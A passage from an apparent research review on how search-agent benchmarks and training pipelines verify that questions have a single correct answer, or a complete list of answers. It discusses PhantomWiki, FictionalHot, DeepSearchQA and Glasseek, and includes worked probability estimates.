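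*Marco DeepResearch* compares agents trained on the same number of questions with and without the attack loop, which isolates the loop's effect well. The agent trained on checked questions scored 2.3 points higher on BrowseComp-ZH (26.8 against 24.5) but 0.4 points lower on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions (13.8 against 14.2). It also gained 2.3 points on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 1.3 on another search benchmark. With 200 to 300 questions, each BrowseComp score has a standard error of about 2.5 points from sampling alone, so the results are compatible with a modest benefit or with none. Even a clear gain would not show how many ambiguous questions remained after checking.

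A strong agent also answered only 29.0% of this pipeline's questions, compared with 51.7% of existing open-source ones. *Marco DeepResearch* treats this as a sign of greater difficulty. That is probably partly right, but undetected second answers would also lower the rate.

Correctness is a separate concern in Peng and colleagues' data. If 89.4% of single-step answers are correct, as the human review suggests, and mistakes are independent, then all four answers are correct in about 64% of four-step chains. Mistakes may well cluster in a few chains, which would make the true share higher.

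Lin and colleagues had people verify all 140 questions in their medical benchmark, and each question had to have a unique answer. This is good evidence for the benchmark, but not for the much larger set of training questions. *FORT-Searcher* gives more direct evidence about training data because it reports annotators' uniqueness figures from before and after refinement. Similar figures for an attack loop would show much more about its effect than benchmark scores do.

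### What a failed search for rivals shows

If an attacker finds a valid second answer, the question is ambiguous. If it finds none, the question is more likely to have only one answer, but how much more likely depends on the attacker's chance of finding a second answer when one exists.

Suppose that 70% of the original questions have only one answer and that the attacker never rejects these. If the evidence for a second answer is in the index, each search has an independent 30% chance of finding that answer. The table shows the share of accepted questions that have only one answer.

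| Searches per question | Every rival is in the index | Half of the rivals are in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 73% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% |

A larger search budget helps a lot when the index covers everything. If half of the rivals are missing, however, the share can't rise above 82%, and most of the benefit comes from the first five searches. After that, a different search engine or a broader index would help more than further searches with the same tool. The Attacker's ten rounds have the same limitation. If it relies on cast lists in every round, it may never find Caine's voice role.

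The harm from a missed answer also depends on what the solver can find. For some of its training experiments, *REDSearcher* replaces the web with a local collection of tens of millions of documents. The collection includes pages saved during question writing so that the evidence for the reference answers is available. As with BrowseComp-Plus, a second answer missing from the collection does little harm unless someone reuses the questions with the live web.

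Stricter checks also discard good questions. If a strong agent has a 10% chance of solving a valid question on each attempt, a rule that requires at least one success in four attempts discards the question 66% of the time. Requiring four favorable verdicts has a similar effect. If each model correctly accepts a clear question 95% of the time, all four accept it 81% of the time. If a harder question lowers that rate to 80% per model, all four accept it only 41% of the time.

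Replacing discarded questions can be cheap. Peng and colleagues spent an average of $0.28 per example on language models, so discarding half of the finished examples would raise the cost to about $0.56 per accepted example. But the replacements must pass the same checks, so the final set would still have too few of the hardest questions.

Goel and colleagues intentionally drop questions that their word-matching retriever can't support, because the agent trains with that retriever and would have little chance of solving them. That is a good reason to exclude them for that agent, but they might be useful with a better retriever, since finding their evidence may depend on recognizing the same idea in different words.

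When a strong agent fails every attempt, the pipeline could check the agent's answers before discarding the question. If one of them meets every condition, the question is ambiguous, and the developers can add a detail or accept both answers. If each answer fails at least one condition and the evidence for the reference answer is sound, the question is more likely to be hard than ambiguous and may be worth keeping.

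## Test sets in which every correct answer is listed

Developers can avoid relying on failed searches for a second answer by inventing the world that the questions are about, so that they know every fact in it. They can also write questions that ask for all the correct answers and have people compile the full list in advance.

### A world with no missing facts

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates a fictional population and a small encyclopedia about it. The software builds family trees by adding parents and children one at a time, then makes pairs of people friends at random. Each person gets a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies. The software uses fixed sentence patterns to turn these facts into a short article, with lines such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." Gong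 and colleagues also tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

For each question, the software also writes a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language. The Prolog program holds every fact about the population, along with rules such as

nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).

Y is X's nephew if X has a sibling A whose son is Y. Prolog then finds every person who satisfies the query.

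One of the paper's sample questions is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" In an invented population, David is the only birdwatcher, and his friends are Maria and Omar. Maria's only sibling is Peter, who has two sons, and Omar's only sibling is Ruth, who has one. Prolog would find three answers:

| Birdwatcher | Friend | Friend's sibling | Nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
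| David | Maria | Peter | Leo |
| David | Maria | Peter | Sam |
| David | Omar | Ruth | Theo |

There are exactly three nephews, although the wording suggests one. There can't be a fourth, because the population has no facts beyond those in the program, so the closed-world assumption is true here. But the list is complete only under the program's definitions. Many English speakers would also call a wife's brother's son a nephew, and the program's rule leaves him out.

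The questions become more ambiguous as the population grows. If hobbies are spread evenly over 600 options, a person has about an 8% chance of sharing a hobby with someone else in a population of 50, and about a 56% chance in a population of 500. With 5,000 people, each hobby has about eight followers, so nearly every question that identifies someone only by hobby has several answers. The published experiments use unique names, but the software can also repeat names, which would allow tests with people who share one.

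Gong and colleagues prompted models to list every answer and scored the lists with F1, which, like the AnsF1 reward, penalizes both wrong and missing answers. With articles on 5,000 people, GPT-4o scored 10.1 out of 100 when it received the four articles that best matched the question, and 36.9 when it could run its own searches. Most of that gap probably comes from questions with several steps, since one search rarely finds the articles for every step. Four articles are also too few for many one-step questions. For example, if eight people watch birds, four articles can reveal at most half of them.

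### Why FictionalHot gives no such guarantee

A test set about an invented world doesn't necessarily list every correct answer. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a test set, FictionalHot, to stop agents from answering from memory. They sampled 10% of the questions in seven standard benchmarks and had GPT-5 replace the real names with invented ones, so that Taylor Swift became "Lila Starling". GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia articles about the invented people and things, including a new fact to serve as the reference answer. Li and colleagues then added these articles to the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

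They call the result "a closed-world benchmark", but only the collection of documents is closed. They don't describe listing every fact in the new articles or checking for second answers. If GPT-5 gave Lila Starling two record labels, a question about her label would have two correct answers but only one reference answer. A question that describes someone without naming them could also fit a real person elsewhere in Wikipedia.

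The original questions came from the same seven benchmarks where the A²Search audit found alternative answers for 7% to 20% of questions. Rewriting may have added to that ambiguity, or it may have removed some, since a new article might mention only one label.

We can learn little about this from the reported scores. An agent trained with Li and colleagues' method gave the reference answer to 6.1% of the questions. When they replaced the collection with Google Search, which has no pages about the invented people, the agent still scored 5.9%. Removing the only documents that state the answers should have lowered the score towards the 0.1% that the underlying model got without searching, although Li and colleagues expected no change. So most of the agent's few correct answers probably didn't depend on the invented articles.

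### Asking for the whole list

The second approach uses real facts. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions, many of which ask for a complete list. One asks for every country that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The correct answer includes every country that qualifies, so a second valid country isn't a flaw in the question.

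But the list still has to be complete. If G is the reference list and Q(y) means that y meets every condition, the developers need to know that

for every y, if Q(y) then y ∈ G.

A question with a unique answer is the special case in which G has one member. If a question asks for a list, it is therefore not a problem for it to have several correct answers, but it is no easier to show that none are missing.

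Gupta and colleagues rely on agreement between people. The person who wrote each question supplied an answer, and three reviewers then researched the question without seeing that answer. Disagreements went to a further review to determine whether the original answer was incomplete or wrong, the reviewer was mistaken, or the question was ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues dropped the ambiguous questions.

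This is much stronger than a check that starts from the reference answer, but it can still miss items that are hard to find. If each of the four people has an independent 30% chance of overlooking an item, all four will overlook it less than 1% of the time. If the item is obscure and each person has a 90% chance of overlooking it, all four will overlook it 66% of the time.

The overlap between independent lists would give a rough estimate of how many answers everyone missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. If one person finds 10 items, another finds 8, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. Together they have found 13, so about three are probably missing. The estimate would be too low if both people used the same search engine and so tended to find the same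 items. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much their reviewers' lists overlapped.

The choice of questions probably contributes as much to completeness as the reviewers do. A World Bank table has a row for each country, so a reviewer can check every one. Another question lists eight game consoles to choose from. Many of the printed examples name an official source, as the World Bank question does, and their answer lists are complete as long as the source is. There is no comparable table for checking a question about every novelist who kept a lighthouse.

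### Scores and common omissions

Gupta and colleagues report F1 and the share of answers that are fully correct, with no missing or extra items. In January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the highest average F1, at 81.9, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. Another 10.3% contained every reference item plus at least one extra.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives 94.2% for Anthropic's June 2026 model, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard lists an F1 of 95.0 in July for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The share of complete lists can be well below the F1, and in January the gap was 16 points. Still, at this level, mistakes in the reference lists could account for a noticeable part of the remaining errors.

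The grading model counts any item outside the reference list as excessive, even if it is correct. If the list has four countries and an agent finds those four plus a valid fifth, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.89 and its answer no longer counts as fully correct. This is the same error as marking "David Ruffin" wrong, except that F1 still gives partial credit.

Gupta and colleagues say that agents often find most of a list but miss its obscure items. Agents also stop too early, or add doubtful items to try to cover everything. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that should have contained all the data, couldn't open it and gave up.

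Agents can miss famous items too. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, describes one such run on its *DeepSearchQA* page. The question asked for universities that appear in three different rankings. The agent named Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford because it never searched separately for one of the rankings. Its F1 would have been 0.57. Popularity bias can't explain why an agent would miss Stanford, so the queries were at fault here.

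OpenRouter also tested the same models with different search services and search budgets. The table gives the share of fully correct lists for Claude Opus 5:

| Search service | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| Perplexity | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| Exa | 33.3% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

These scores are lower than those on other leaderboards partly because the model could read only excerpts from the search results, not full pages. The runs also covered different numbers of questions, so small differences in score mean little. But the turn budget had a very large effect. With a single turn, the model failed to produce the correct list for more than 60% of the questions, and some uniqueness checks allow only about one search.

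### The uniqueness condition in Glasseek

Some developers of single-answer questions have tried to define uniqueness precisely enough to build it in. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, do this in the system whose method *Bathys* later adopted. A model starts from a target t and writes several core clues. If Cᵢ is the set of candidates that fit clue i, the condition is

|Cᵢ| ≥ τ for every core clue, and C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … = {t},

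where τ is a minimum number of candidates. Each clue alone must leave several possibilities open, but only the target may fit them all.

A program could compute this exactly over PhantomWiki's facts. Glasseek works with the open web, which has no complete set of facts to compute over. Models build its tree of clues, and the record for each core clue includes a list of candidates. If any of these lists is incomplete, their intersection may be missing correct answers.

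In the Port Arlen example, the list for "novelist born in Port Arlen" might contain Calder and two others, and the list for "novelist who kept a lighthouse" might contain Calder and three others. Only Calder is on both lists, so the condition appears to hold. Tomas Wray also fits both clues, but he is missing from the intersection if even one list omits him. If each list has an independent 90% chance of including him, he is in the intersection of three lists 73% of the time and of five lists 59% of the time. Adding clues therefore makes it easier to miss a rival that fits them all, although it also makes such a rival less likely to exist.

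Like other pipelines, Glasseek replaces names in the clues with descriptions, so "Port Arlen" might become "a harbour town". The formal condition for the finished question refers to chains that include both the clue texts and the original names. If a candidate has to be consistent with those hidden names, a lighthouse-keeping novelist from another harbour town fails the condition but still fits the question the solver sees.

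In practice, two verifying agents make the decision. One searches for a different target that also satisfies the question and sends the question back for repair if it finds one. The other tries to solve the question from scratch and must arrive at the reference answer. Pang and colleagues say that these checks together provide "high confidence" that the question has one intended answer, which is a reasonable description. The set notation defines what the question should achieve, but the evidence that it does so is still that a search found no other valid target.

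### Measuring false verification directly

When every correct answer is known, a tester can measure how often a checker wrongly certifies a question as having one answer. For example, if a PhantomWiki population has three birdwatchers, David, Maria and Omar, then the question "Who is the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" has three correct answers. The tester gives the checker only David's article and records whether it certifies the question as having one answer. The checker's rate of false verification is the share it certifies over many such questions.

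Hobby questions suit this test because each person's hobby is in a separate article. "Who is the friend of David?" works less well because David's article lists all his friends, which reveals that the question is ambiguous.

The test should also include questions with one answer. A second population could be identical except that Maria and Omar collect stamps, which leaves David as the only birdwatcher. The checker still receives the same question and article, so it must pass both versions at the same rate, however capable it is, and such a check can't raise the share of unique questions. The best reply in both cases is that the article doesn't establish whether the answer is unique, so this version of the test measures how often a model's replies go beyond what the article supports.

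To find out where a real check goes wrong, an experimenter would vary the documents:

| Documents given to the checker | What can cause a false pass |
|---|---|
| One person's article | The checker assumes that nobody else fits |
| Results of a search for "David" | The query leads away from the others |
| Results of a search for the question | The retriever or the cutoff leaves the others out |
| All three people's articles | The checker overlooks or ignores the others |

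The experiment would take little compute, since PhantomWiki can generate a population of 100,000 with its articles and questions in under six minutes on eight processor cores. With 500 ambiguous questions, a false verification rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

Gong and colleagues used PhantomWiki to test how well models answer questions, not how well they judge whether an answer is unique. Neither they, Li and colleagues, nor Gupta and colleagues report a false verification rate. The AmbigDocs study came fairly close to measuring one when it gave models a single passage about one of several namesakes. A plain RAG check would presumably have passed many of those questions, but the study didn't count how many.

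The same measurement is possible with real questions. One could reword a DeepSearchQA question to ask "Which country…?", pick one country from the reference list as the supposed answer, and run a pipeline's usual check on the live web. If the check passes the question, it has made an error. The list doesn't have to be complete, because two confirmed answers are enough to show that a question is ambiguous. Only the comparison group, the questions that really have one answer, needs complete lists.

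### From closed collections to the web

If a question has two correct answers in an accurate collection of real documents, it also has at least two on the web, as long as the facts haven't changed. But a question with only one correct answer in the collection may have others on the web.

Error rates measured in an invented world are harder to transfer to the web. PhantomWiki's articles average about 160 tokens and share the same sentence patterns, so a retriever has little basis for ranking one birdwatcher above another. None of these people is famous, and no model remembers them from its training data. On the web, differences in article length, wording, fame and what the model remembers can all hide a second answer. A check that searches for the question would therefore probably miss fewer other correct answers in PhantomWiki than on the web. An experimenter could add these differences one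 at a time, for example by making Maria's article much longer or mentioning David in 50 other articles, and measure how much each one raises the error rate.

*DR Tulu 2* offers encouraging evidence that search skills can transfer. Chen, Faria and colleagues trained agents on local document collections, and these agents did as well as agents trained with live web search, in general web search, finance and science. The collections contained web pages that an agent was likely to look for, so they were much more like the web than PhantomWiki is. The result also concerns how well agents answer questions, which they can learn to do even if a collection omits every rival answer, whereas the error rate of a uniqueness check depends directly on which rivals are missing.

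Comparisons between checks should transfer to the web better than their miss rates do. If one check misses half as many second answers as another in PhantomWiki, it may well do better on the web too. But if it does better because it reads pages more carefully, it will lose much of that advantage when the search results never include the page with the second answer. Running both checks with live search on a few hundred real questions with two confirmed answers would show whether the same check still does better.
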